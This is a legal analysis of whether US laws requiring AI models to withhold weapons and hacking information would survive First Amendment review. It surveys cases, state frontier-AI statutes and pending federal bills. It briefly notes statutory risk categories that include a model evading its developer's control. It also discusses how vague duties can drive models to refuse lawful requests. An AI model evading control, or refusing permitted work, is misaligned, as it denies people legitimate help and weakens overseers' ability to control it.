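# Can the law require AI models to withhold weapons information? The First Amendment test

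## The question and the legal tests it turns on

A large language model is software that is trained on very large amounts of text and answers requests in words or computer code. The companies behind the best-known models already train them to refuse some requests, including many about biological weapons and cyberattacks. A mandated refusal is a legal requirement that a model withhold a class of information or help, regardless of what its developer would have chosen. In the United States, any such requirement must comply with the First Amendment to the Constitution, which provides that "Congress shall make no law ... abridging the freedom of speech". The Fourteenth Amendment extends this rule to the states. No court appears to have ruled on a mandated refusal concerning weapons, and the courts have not settled whether a model's answer is speech.

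The first federal judge to consider whether a chatbot's output is speech left the question open. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the maker of a companion chatbot after her fourteen-year-old son, who had exchanged messages with it for months, killed himself. Judge Anne Conway ruled in May 2025 that the firm could invoke its users' right to receive the chatbot's words, but she declined, at that early point in the case, to rule that those words were speech. The parties settled in January 2026, so no appellate court reviewed the question (Dobson Santiago, *The Listener's First Amendment*, 2026). Also in May 2025, a Georgia judge decided *Walters v. OpenAI*, a radio host's suit over a false ChatGPT answer. OpenAI won under ordinary defamation rules, and the judge did not address whether the answer was speech.

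The closest live case concerns a Minnesota law on images, which took effect on August 1, 2026. It bars website operators, software developers and others from letting users turn a photograph of an identifiable person into a realistic picture showing an intimate body part that the original did not show. Elon Musk's company xAI sued, calling the law a content-based restriction on speech. The district judge refused an injunction in September, mainly because xAI had delayed and shown no irreparable harm, according to the litigation tracker AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reported that the federal appeals court in St. Louis put the law on hold on October 2 during the appeal. The one-sentence order gave no reasons, according to CBS Minnesota coverage relayed in Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court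 Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). It therefore gives little guidance on how the First Amendment applies to what an AI tool produces.

Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports on a second pending suit, which relates more closely to weapons. A widow alleges that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the shooting at Florida State University that killed her husband, and she has told a federal court that the First Amendment does not shield OpenAI.

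Courts have not ruled on the subject, but the legal scholar Sunstein (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment*, regards most of it as established principles applied to a new setting. One basic question he considers unanswered is whether people have a constitutional right to see, hear or read something that an AI produced.

### How a model comes to refuse

Developers build refusal into a model at several stages. During training, they reward the model for declining some requests and answering others, until it declines similar requests without being instructed to. They can also leave hazardous texts out of the training data. Once the model is in use, its operator supplies standing instructions that it receives before each user's message. Separate programs, called filters or classifiers, can scan requests and answers and block either.

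Models trained to refuse certain requests tend to do so, but not always consistently. In April 2023 Sunstein asked ChatGPT for an advertisement falsely claiming that chocolate brownies prevent cancer, and it declined. The same day, given a slightly different wording, it wrote one making the same claim for aspirin. Models have changed a great deal since then, but it still matters legally whether a law punishes every forbidden answer or requires reasonable precautions. Developers also have less control over the safeguards on open-weight models, whose numerical parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Filters on the developer's servers don't cover downloaded copies, and a user with some skill can train the refusals away.

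### The government-action rule

The Free Speech Clause restrains only government. The leading recent statement of this rule is the Supreme Court's 2019 decision in *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck*, which FindLaw reproduces. A private nonprofit, designated by the city and closely regulated by the state, ran the public access channels on Manhattan's cable system. It suspended two producers who had made a film critical of it, and they sued under the First Amendment. They lost because the nonprofit was a private actor. The Court held that neither a government licence nor heavy regulation makes a private company a state actor unless the company performs a function that governments have traditionally and exclusively performed, and few functions meet that description.

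An AI developer's own refusal therefore raises no constitutional issue, even if it is overcautious or politically slanted. A user who is refused an answer about a pathogen can complain or try another company, but has no First Amendment claim against the developer. If a law requires the refusal, the user may see the same message, but the legislature has made the choice and the law can be challenged.

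Legal liability complicates this division. The Free Speech Center's *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI* argues that if courts hold developers broadly liable for harm that follows from chatbot advice, developers will restrict what their models say to avoid lawsuits. These restrictions would be voluntary in form, but the liability rule behind them would still be government action, and damages can restrict speech much as a statute does. That is why the Supreme Court could impose First Amendment limits on defamation suits in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964).

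### The order of a court's questions

A judge hearing a challenge to a law requiring AI models to withhold weapons information would ask, roughly in this order, whether the law restricts speech, whether that speech falls in an unprotected category, whether the law is a prior restraint, whether it is content-based, which level of scrutiny applies, and whether the law satisfies it. An early answer can end the case.

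The first question is whether the First Amendment applies at all, which lawyers call coverage. If it does, a court must still decide whether the Amendment bars the restriction, which is the question of protection. Governments lawfully restrict a good deal of speech that the Amendment covers. Where the Amendment does not apply, a law usually needs only a rational connection to a legitimate aim, a lenient test known as rational-basis review.

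A legislature cannot avoid First Amendment coverage by its choice of words. The U.S. Supreme Court most recently applied this principle in *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), which concerned a Colorado law that barred licensed counsellors from practising conversion therapy on minors. Colorado argued that the law regulated treatment, but eight of the nine justices held that it regulated speech as applied to a counsellor who only talked with her clients. If a model's answers are speech, calling them "technical assistance" or a "product feature" in a statute would not change that.

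The First Amendment does not protect a few categories of speech, which governments may restrict for their content because they have done so throughout American history. The U.S. Supreme Court named fraud, defamation and "fighting words" as examples in *Chiles*. Lyons (2026), in *AI Speech is Protected, But Not Immune From Liability*, also lists incitement, true threats and obscenity, and Sunstein includes extortion and criminal solicitation. Sunstein's main point is that such speech is equally unprotected when a machine produces it. He thinks a law requiring developers to stop their models from producing it might well raise no constitutional problem. But he warns that a statute that simply forbade AI to produce "speech that is unprotected" could be void for vagueness, since few people could work out what it banned.

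Hazardous technical information is not its own category of unprotected speech. Much of it is crime-facilitating speech, which gives someone information useful for committing a crime, whether or not the speaker wants the crime to happen. A government could argue that a particular answer is incitement or part of a crime. If that failed, it would have to prove a long tradition of restricting such speech. This is hard after *Chiles*, in which the U.S. Supreme Court demanded "persuasive" historical evidence and refused to let Colorado combine several narrow traditions into one broad new category.

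A prior restraint is a government order or licence requirement that stops speech before it occurs, rather than punishing it afterwards. Courts view prior restraints with particular suspicion. Mark and Scher, who favour restrictions on releasing dangerous models, distinguish two forms in *Governing AI R&D* (2025). An order keeping research unpublished is a "classic" prior restraint, which the government can justify only by showing a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. A requirement that developers get approval before releasing a model is an "administrative" prior restraint, and they expect courts to accept it if its procedures give developers enough safeguards. Of the five kinds of law that could require models to refuse (an output ban, an assistance offence, a safeguards duty, a release licence and an export licence), the two licences are the most open to challenge as prior restraints.

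A law is content-based if it applies because of the subject or message of what someone says. A statute that forbids models to discuss how to make biological weapons is content-based on its face, while a cap on a data centre's electricity use is not, even if it means models answer fewer questions. Viewpoint discrimination is a worse form of content regulation, in which the government permits one opinion on a subject and forbids another. Colorado's law failed on this ground because it let a counsellor help a client accept a same-sex attraction but forbade helping the client try to change it. NetChoice, a technology trade association, reads the decision as a direct warning to states whose AI bills prohibit certain outputs. That reading fits a bill that enforces an official opinion better than a weapons rule, which takes no side in any debate.

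In *Chiles*, the U.S. Supreme Court restated two situations in which a law that affects speech escapes the strict rules because it targets conduct. In the first, the law restricts speech only because the speech is integrally related to unlawful conduct, as with offers to sell contraband. In the second, the law restricts expressive conduct for reasons unrelated to the message. For example, a ban on outdoor fires applies to a protester who burns a flag as it does to anyone else. A law that mostly regulates conduct is not exempt from the strict rules on that basis when the government applies it to speech alone.

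The answers so far determine the level of scrutiny, which is the amount of justification a court demands. Courts generally apply strict scrutiny to content-based laws, and few laws survive it. The law must serve a compelling interest by the least speech-restrictive effective means. Courts apply intermediate scrutiny to many content-neutral laws, which must serve an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. The boundary between the two levels is less firm than these definitions suggest. Justice Elena Kagan wrote separately in *Chiles* that a content-based law that favors no viewpoint poses a "different and more difficult question".

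Preventing mass death from a biological weapon is as strong an interest as a government can assert, so argument will centre on the last question, which is what the evidence shows about whether the law is needed and how closely it fits the danger. Restricting a model that only repeats what any library holds would protect nobody, so much depends on uplift, the ability to cause harm that a person gains from a model beyond what other sources already give.

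### Four sample requests

The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Chiles* that what matters is whether a law regulates speech "in the case at hand". The counsellor in that case brought an as-applied challenge, which attacks one use of a law, rather than a facial challenge, which attacks the law across its applications. A statute can thus be valid for one request to a model and invalid for another, so the tests are easier to follow with specific requests in mind.

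In the first sample request, a student asks how a pathogen causes disease, and the model answers much as a textbook would. In the second, someone trying to make a biological weapon describes a failed laboratory step and asks the model to find the fault. In the third, a user asks for working exploit code, which uses a flaw in software to do something the software's owner has not allowed. In the fourth, a user tells an agent, a model with tools that let it act on other computers, to break into a system.

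| Request | How general the answer is | Availability elsewhere | What a person must still do before harm occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook answer about a pathogen | Suits any reader | Libraries and courses | Almost everything, beginning with the decision to do harm |
| Laboratory troubleshooting for a weapon | Fits one person's project | Partly in print, partly in the experience of specialists | The laboratory work and the attack |
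| Working exploit code | Fits one flaw, on every system that has it | Often public for old flaws, scarce for new ones | Choose a target and run the program |
| Agent told to carry out an intrusion | Fits one target | From a skilled and willing intruder | Nothing after the instruction |

How general an answer is affects whether giving it resembles publishing or taking part in a crime. A textbook passage reaches thousands of people with lawful purposes, while help tailored to one weapon project has the close causal connection to separately unlawful conduct that was missing in *Chiles*. Whether the information is available elsewhere affects how much the answer would help someone build a weapon (its "uplift"), and therefore whether the government can show that its law would achieve anything.

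Human judgement matters because the case for treating a model's answers as speech rests largely on the person who receives them. Dobson Santiago describes that person as someone who reads the words, weighs them, believes or doubts them, and then acts on them. This description fits the student well, but it fits the person who asked for exploit code less well, because the program works whether or not anyone reads it. It hardly fits the agent's user, who may never see the commands that carry out the intrusion. At a Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026) panel in September, Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy & Technology said that chatbots clearly involve speech interests, above all those of their users. She considered it an open question whether and how the First Amendment applies once an AI system acts in the world.

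A person can be responsible for what an AI agent does even when no one is at the keyboard. In a ruling that Techdirt covered in August 2026, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that under the federal hacking law a person does the "accessing", not the AI agent. It can be hard to establish which person that is.

The asker's purpose is hard to account for because a model usually has only the asker's word for it. A vaccine researcher may need much of the same troubleshooting help as a weapon-maker. Security staff run exploit code against their own systems to check whether a repair worked, and a company may hire testers to break into its network. A law that describes only the forbidden answer, without regard to purpose, will keep it from these people too.

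## Laws that would make a model refuse

A legislature can try to make models withhold weapons information without describing the forbidden answers. It can punish knowing help, require precautions, or keep a model off the market until an official approves it. The table gives five kinds of law that could make a model refuse, each with simplified sample wording.

| Kind of law | Model clause | What breaks it |
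|---|---|---|
| Output ban | "No AI model may provide instructions for making a biological weapon or code for attacking a computer system." | One forbidden answer |
| Assistance offence | "No person may knowingly help someone, through an AI model, to prepare a biological attack or a cyberattack." | Help from a person who knows of the plan |
| Safeguards duty | "A developer must take reasonable measures to prevent catastrophic misuse of its models." | Poor precautions, even if no harm follows |
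| Release licence | "No developer may release a covered model until the regulator has approved it." | Release without approval |
| Export licence | "No person may release a listed model, or listed technical information, to a foreign national without a licence." | An unlicensed transfer |

Only the output ban specifies what a model may not produce. It is also the strictest of the five, because a single prohibited answer violates it even if the developer was careful, and a loosely worded category could cover the student's textbook question. The closest enacted law is Minnesota's on "nudified" photographs, which is on hold and doesn't concern weapons.

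An assistance offence depends on what the helper knows. Section 842(p) of the federal criminal code, for example, already forbids a person to teach someone how to make a weapon of mass destruction while knowing that the student intends to use the lesson in a violent federal crime. A company whose model answers millions of people seldom knows what any one of them intends. Such an offence would therefore give the company little reason to build in refusals, unless courts treated warning signs in a conversation as knowledge.

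The two licences work indirectly. A regulator can withhold approval from a model that answers certain questions, and the developer will then train it to refuse them, although the statute contains nothing about refusals. An export licence may also be required for individual answers, because the law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export (a "deemed export"). In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export law to shut down two Anthropic models with advanced hacking abilities, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu.

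No American statute in force appears to expressly require an AI model to withhold information about weapons. Congress has passed no law on the most capable models. Three states have, and all three require plans and reports and set penalties for breaking the plans.

### What California, New York and Illinois enacted

California acted first, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. He had vetoed a stricter bill a year earlier, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The Act covers "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish"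 a safety plan called a frontier AI framework, according to the text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from AGORA, a database of AI legislation. The plan must describe, among other things, how the company decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, how it applies "mitigations" and how it protects unreleased model weights from theft. The list of required contents does not mention refusals, filters or forbidden subjects.

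New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it, and the amended version of March 2026 closely follows California's law, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). California's law requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic, while the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one.

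Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 into law on July 6, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026). The bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, repeats California's framework clause almost word for word and adds a yearly independent audit. A similar bill that did not become law, SB 3261, would have imposed a real duty to have safeguards.

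The timetables also differ, as the law firms Wiley and Davis Wright Tremaine explain in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* and *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), respectively.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
| Safety plan required from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2028 |
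| Usual deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

In all three states the attorney general can seek these penalties from a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework, so a company's published promise becomes a legal obligation. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that California has no systematic way to check compliance and must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The Illinois audit partly addresses that objection, but only from 2028.

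New York and Illinois also forbid large developers from operating a frontier model in the state without a current "disclosure statement" on file. The statement mainly identifies the company, its owners and its contact people. The requirement is closer to registration than to a release licence, because neither statute makes filing depend on an official's judgement that the model is safe.

Supporters of these laws consider their modest requirements a merit. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's report for the American Enterprise Institute, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. The laws also matter outside the three states, because developers of the most advanced models operate nationwide. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine regards the three statutes as a de facto national standard.

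### How the statutes define catastrophic risk

The three states use the same definition of the danger that a plan must address. A "catastrophic risk" is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to death or serious injury for more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must do so in one of three ways:

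- by giving "expert-level assistance" to someone who is making or releasing a nuclear, radiological, biological or chemical weapon;
- by carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
- by evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes the risk from information that the public can already get "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model, the statutes' term for a broadly trained, general-purpose AI model. This exemption is a rough legal version of uplift. It does not settle how hard the other source may be to find, or whether a clear answer that a model assembles from scattered public facts is "substantially similar" to those facts.

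The textbook answer about a pathogen falls outside the definition because libraries hold the same material and because the answer is not expert-level help with a weapon. Laboratory troubleshooting for a weapon is the central case the definition covers. Even if the general method is published, advice tailored to one person's failed step probably isn't.

The weapons and cyberattack clauses mostly do not cover working exploit code. The weapons clause does not list computer attacks, and the cyberattack clause concerns what a model does without human oversight, so neither seems to cover a model that gives code to a person who then chooses a target and runs it. The cyberattack clause can cover an agent told to carry out an intrusion, but it might not apply if a user supervises each step, and few single break-ins cause a billion dollars of damage. The original text of a federal bill, *The FRONTIER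 Act* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026), uses the same thresholds but adds a cyber category to the list of weapons, which would narrow the gap.

The state statutes describe the danger from biological weapons as assistance, which a chatbot gives in words, but they describe the danger from cyberattacks as conduct. A developer arguing that these laws restrict speech would therefore have a better case on biological weapons than on cyberattacks.

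### Bills that would go further

Some legislators have proposed a standard for the safeguards themselves. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to put reasonable safeguards in place before releasing a model and prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). The Illinois General Assembly's SB 3261, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, would similarly require a large developer to "implement appropriate safeguards to prevent unreasonable catastrophic risk" and forbid it to deploy a model that posed such a risk. SB 53 holds a company responsible for breaking its own plan, and either of these bills would also hold it responsible for having a plan that was too weak.

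Three bills in Congress would give the federal government a larger role in regulating AI: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, according to *The strongest AI bills yet*, an issue of the newsletter Transformer (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). None was law as of December 4, 2026, and none would override stronger state laws.

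The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the original in July 2026 (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). According to the newsletter Policy Gradients, this version allowed the Commerce Secretary to suspend a model's development or deployment, and would have taken precedence over new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. It sets no binding federal safety standards, so it resembles the state laws but adds a power to block models.

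Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get a licence before releasing an advanced model, and independent verification organisations would do the testing. President Trump also established federal reviews of new models by executive order in 2026, but Roll Call described those as voluntary.

The SAFE AI Act would require AI models to meet government safety standards and let the Commerce Secretary block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Its sponsors, Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy, published an outline on November 19 (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026) and later a discussion draft. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used or released them. Developers would also be liable for unintended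 actions that their models took against third parties.

According to the draft text quoted by Hashim and colleagues, the regulator could make companies "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Those powers concern how companies develop models and have little to do with what a model tells a user. The safety standards could include a refusal rule, but the regulator would still have to write them. Most of the bill's measures would not take effect for 18 months, although the Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost at once.

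*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarised a September Reuters report on a fourth proposal, which had no published text at the time. Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a duty of care requiring developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block some releases, and companies could challenge those decisions in federal court. Unlike the three House and Senate bills that Transformer compared, this draft would override state AI laws.

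### When a safeguards duty becomes a refusal rule

A law that requires safeguards can restrict a model's answers without mentioning them. If the risk is that a model will answer questions with expert-level help on a biological weapon, reducing that risk means giving fewer of those answers or giving them to fewer people. A developer could check customers' identities and credentials and reserve the most sensitive help for known laboratories, but the model would still refuse an anonymous member of the public. Under wording like that of SB 3261, a company whose model freely gave the laboratory troubleshooting in the second sample request would struggle to argue that its safeguards were "appropriate".

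Uncertainty about the standard would push companies to refuse even more. A developer that cannot tell where "unreasonable" risk begins has good reason to refuse requests that fall well short of it, since it faces a penalty for answering too much, while most of the harm from excessive refusal falls on users. The vaccine researcher might then lose lawful help that no legislator meant to forbid.

The enacted state laws exert less pressure. Under California's SB 53, the attorney general could seek up to $1 million if a company broke a promise in its framework that its models would decline to help with biological weapons. But the company chose that promise and can change it if it publishes the new framework and its reasons within 30 days. SB 53 does not require a minimum number of refusals or any particular method. A user whose request was refused would have difficulty showing that California,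 rather than the developer, had required the refusal.

Defenders of a safeguards duty can answer that it regulates product design, much as safety law regulates car brakes. The state frameworks partly support this reading, because they cover the security of model weights, internal governance and incident response, none of which restricts a model's output. A duty of reasonable care also differs from an output ban, because one bad answer would not breach it if the company had taken careful precautions. The Senate proposal appears to rest on this theory, since its reported duty concerns how companies design their products.

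The comparison with brakes works well for an agent told to break into a computer system, because a safeguard that stops the agent prevents an act against someone else's computer. It works less well for a chatbot's advice, because the disputed design feature is whether the product will convey certain information. It is hard to deny that the statutes cover information, since their definition of catastrophic risk exempts publicly accessible "information that a frontier model outputs". That exemption would otherwise serve no purpose.

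The way a developer distributes a model also affects how closely the duty resembles a refusal rule. A company that runs a model on its own servers can use filters, account checks or monitoring, so it can comply without making the model refuse everyone. The developer of an open-weight model cannot use any of these on downloaded copies. If changes to the training did not reduce the risk enough, the developer could comply only by withholding the model, including all the lawful answers it could have given.

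## Is a model's answer speech, and whose?

An AI model has no constitutional rights, as Judge Conway noted in a footnote to her order in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), the companion-chatbot case in the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Anyone who challenges a law that requires a model to refuse requests must therefore show that the law restricts the speech rights of a person or a company. Lawyers have pointed to the rights of the developer, who shapes the answers, and of the user, who may claim a right to read them or to write with the model's help. If all these claims fail, the First Amendment does not cover the law.

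### The developer as speaker or editor

Companies have free-speech rights, as the Supreme Court held in *First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti* (1978) and again in *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010). An AI company chooses the texts its model learns from and the kinds of answers that training rewards. Those choices influence the model's answers, so a law restricting the answers arguably restricts the company's speech. Volokh, Lemley and Henderson (2023), in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output*, compare the company to a publisher who founds a newspaper to report reliably on current events. Hiring reporters and training a model are both ways to produce text without writing it oneself.

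The main precedent is *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned Florida and Texas laws limiting how large social media platforms could remove or rank posts. The Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not examined the laws' full range of applications. A majority also said that a platform engages in expression when it compiles other people's posts into a feed under its own content rules. In *AI + 1A*, a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, Barthold (2026) argues that AI developers edit in the same way when they select training data and set limits on answers. He counts refusals to give hacking instructions or help build illegal weapons among these editorial choices. On that view, a law requiring those refusals takes an editorial decision away from the developer.

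Florida and Texas wanted platforms to carry posts the platforms would rather have removed, whereas a mandated refusal makes a developer leave out material it might have included. Barthold addresses this difference with *Hurley* (1995), in which the organisers of a Boston parade won the right to exclude a gay group. The Court said that an organiser keeps First Amendment protection even if it combines many voices without editing their themes. Barthold infers that a compiler who admits nearly everyone has the same protection. A developer that wanted its model to answer every question could adopt his argument.

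*Moody* is less helpful to developers than this suggests. In a passage reproduced on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, the majority thought that a platform might exercise editorial choice when it curates a feed but not when it transmits direct messages. A chatbot's answer resembles a direct message because it goes privately to one person, and a curated feed because it relies on the company's rules. The privacy group EPIC also stresses that the states lost because they wanted to rebalance public debate. Governments may still regulate curation for other valid reasons, EPIC notes, and preventing a biological attack would be one.

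Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised a more basic doubt in a separate opinion. She imagined platform owners asking an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and letting it decide which posts qualify. She wrote that such technology "may attenuate the connection" between the removals and a human being's right to decide which ideas deserve expression. She posed this as a question and did not answer it.

Salib, a law professor who also advises the Center for AI Safety, argues in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) that a model's answers are not the speech of its developer. He fears that the strictest constitutional tests would defeat effective safety laws. He contrasts a video-game designer, who uses software to tell a particular story, with the developer of a general-purpose model, who wants it to be able to produce almost anything. Most of the model's answers concern matters its staff have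 never considered, and some express opinions they would reject. The staff do not write the model's numerical parameters by hand and cannot tell from them what it will answer next. Salib notes that parents shape their children too, but a child's sentences are not the parents' speech. He argues that the corporation cannot claim the answer as its own either, because its rights derive from those of its people, and none of them has expressed it.

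Mackenzie Austin and Max Levy reached a similar conclusion in the *Stanford Law Review* in 2025. Under their principle of "speech certainty", words are a person's speech only if that person knows what he is saying when he says it. A programmer who writes a fixed message into a program knows what it will display, but a developer does not know in advance what its model will answer, so they argue that the answer is not the developer's speech.

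Barthold replies that the law has never required so much knowledge. Jackson Pollock did not know exactly where his paint would land, and no librarian knows every opinion on the shelves, yet the First Amendment protects both. These examples support him less than he thinks, because Pollock saw each canvas before he exhibited it and every library book has a human author. The legal scholar Dan Burk compares AI text to patterns in clouds, which people may find meaningful although nobody meant anything by them. Volokh and colleagues answer that developers deliberately train models to produce text that people understand, and to favour some kinds of text over others. But they are more cautious than Barthold. They concede that a developer's right to answers that nobody could predict is a hard question, and they do not rest their case on it.

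The objection that developers can't predict a model's answers is stronger against treating a single answer as their speech than against treating a whole class of answers that way. Developers decide which classes of request their models should refuse, and a law that mandates refusal regulates that decision. They also correct results they dislike. Barthold recalls that Google's image generator produced Black Nazis and Asian Vikings in early 2024, and that Google changed the system after public ridicule.

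A developer would still have trouble presenting weapons help as its message, because the leading companies already train their models to withhold it. A company whose rules forbid laboratory troubleshooting for a weapon does not want to convey that answer. It would have a stronger objection to a law that made its model refuse questions the company considers ordinary biology.

### The user as listener

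Volokh and colleagues, like Barthold, think the user's right to receive information is the best reason for the First Amendment to cover AI output. People need information, whatever its source, to govern themselves and to test competing ideas. Three Supreme Court decisions provide most of the support for this view.

In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Court struck down a rule that the Post Office hold foreign communist propaganda until the addressee returned a postcard asking for it. The rule burdened the addressee's rights, even though the sender was a foreign government. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Court overturned a man's conviction for keeping obscene films at home and declared that the Constitution protects a right to "receive information and ideas". In *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), the Court acknowledged that American academics had a First Amendment interest in hearing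 a Belgian Marxist in person, but it allowed the government to keep him out of the country.

If listeners have rights even when the speaker has none, a model's lack of rights does not matter. Volokh and colleagues point out that courts often say the dead have no constitutional rights, yet a law against reading Galileo would violate the rights of living readers. They also imagine a state law restricting AI output that criticises the government or discusses abortion. Courts would be very unlikely to uphold such a law on the ground that no human wrote the output, which is a strong reason to expect some First Amendment coverage.

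Several scholars deny that listeners' rights extend from the works of foreign and dead authors to the output of machines. Karl Manheim and Jeffery Atik would limit these rights to communications that human beings generate. Volokh and colleagues reply that the rights depend on a communication's value to the recipient, and an explanation can be just as useful when software composed it. Lawrence Lessig relies on *Bluman v. FEC* (2011), which upheld a ban on some foreigners' campaign spending even though Americans might have wanted to hear the resulting messages. Volokh and colleagues answer that *Bluman* applies a special rule about foreigners' part in elections and leaves *Lamont* intact.

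A government might argue instead that users have a right only to the information left after it regulates the developer. Barthold thinks *Smith v. California* (1959) rules this out. A Los Angeles ordinance made booksellers liable for stocking obscene books even if they didn't know what was in them. The Court reversed a bookseller's conviction because booksellers would stock only what they had checked, and the public would lose access to lawful books. The decision is a serious problem for an output ban that punishes every forbidden answer, however careful the developer was. It has much less bearing on an assistance offence, which requires knowledge.

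Barthold admits that the precedents have weaknesses. *Stanley* relied partly on the privacy of the home, and he calls *Mandel* "a wash". All three cases also concerned political material or films, while a person troubleshooting a laboratory step wants technical help. Barthold cites *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), where the Court called facts the starting point for much of the speech that advances human knowledge. That supports First Amendment coverage of scientific information in general, and certainly of the student's textbook answer, but it does not establish a right to advice on a weapon.

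Salib accepts that users have a First Amendment interest in AI output, but he considers it a weaker one. In his account, the Amendment has a core of protected speech, surrounded by activities that help produce it, such as listening to someone who has no speech rights. Laws that restrict such listening would face intermediate scrutiny or a more lenient test, which would leave legislators "significant, but not limitless, discretion" to write safety rules.

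His disagreement with Volokh and colleagues is therefore narrower than his title suggests. Both sides think the First Amendment applies when the government limits what people can learn from a model, but they disagree about how much justification the government must give. *Lamont* counts against Salib, since the Court struck down a requirement that people return a postcard before receiving text from a foreign state, which was a small burden. *Mandel* supports him, because the Court put the government's power over immigration ahead of the listeners' interest. Under these precedents, courts would probably apply some First Amendment test to a mandated refusal, but the precedents do not settle which one.

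### The user as author

People also use models to draft letters, edit articles and gather material for later writing. Volokh and colleagues compare the model to a video camera. Several federal appeals courts have protected the right to film police officers in public, because people can later show the film to others. A ban on filming would restrict the camera owner's later speech, even though the camera itself does not speak. They add that "the press" in the First Amendment refers to a technology for reproducing words.

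Sunstein takes a similar view in a passage that Salib quotes. He writes that if the government forbids someone to create material with AI, it is regulating a person, and "[i]t is not relevant that AI generated the text." So he would protect a user's political leaflet whether or not software drafted it, although he regards the right to read AI output as unsettled.

Salib objects that people ask a model questions to get something they have not already thought of, so the answer is no more their speech than a friend's reply would be. Volokh and colleagues would respond that a photographer does not create the street scene either, but decides what to record, as a user decides what to request. The better comparison depends on the use. A person who supplies an argument and asks for a clearer version is writing with a tool, but a student who asks how a pathogen causes disease is mainly reading, although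 the answer may later go into an essay.

Salib also allows for this, and puts tools for speech in his less protected group, along with listening. For weapons information, the theory would mostly help a scientist drafting a paper on laboratory safety or a journalist describing a cyberattack. A person who privately asks a model to fix a failed weapons experiment is not preparing to communicate with others.

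### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Conway compared the chatbot firm to the beer seller in *Craig v. Boren* (1976) and let it invoke its users' rights. In that case, the Supreme Court allowed the seller to challenge a law on behalf of the young men it could not serve. This helps developers, who can bring a case that no individual user has the money or motive to pursue.

The firm still had to show that its chatbot's words were speech, and Conway was not convinced that it had. Its lawyers had likened the chatbot to video games and social media, both of which the Supreme Court has protected, but had not explained how they were alike. She wrote that they "fail to articulate why words strung together by an LLM are speech". On the other side, the Colorado law clinic TLPC had filed a brief arguing that a model's output lacks human intent and expressive purpose. Conway agreed with the firm that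 the intent test applies to cases about expressive conduct, such as flag burning. But she held that all speech must be expressive, and at that stage of the case she found the chatbot closer to Barrett's AI moderator than to a rule written by a person.

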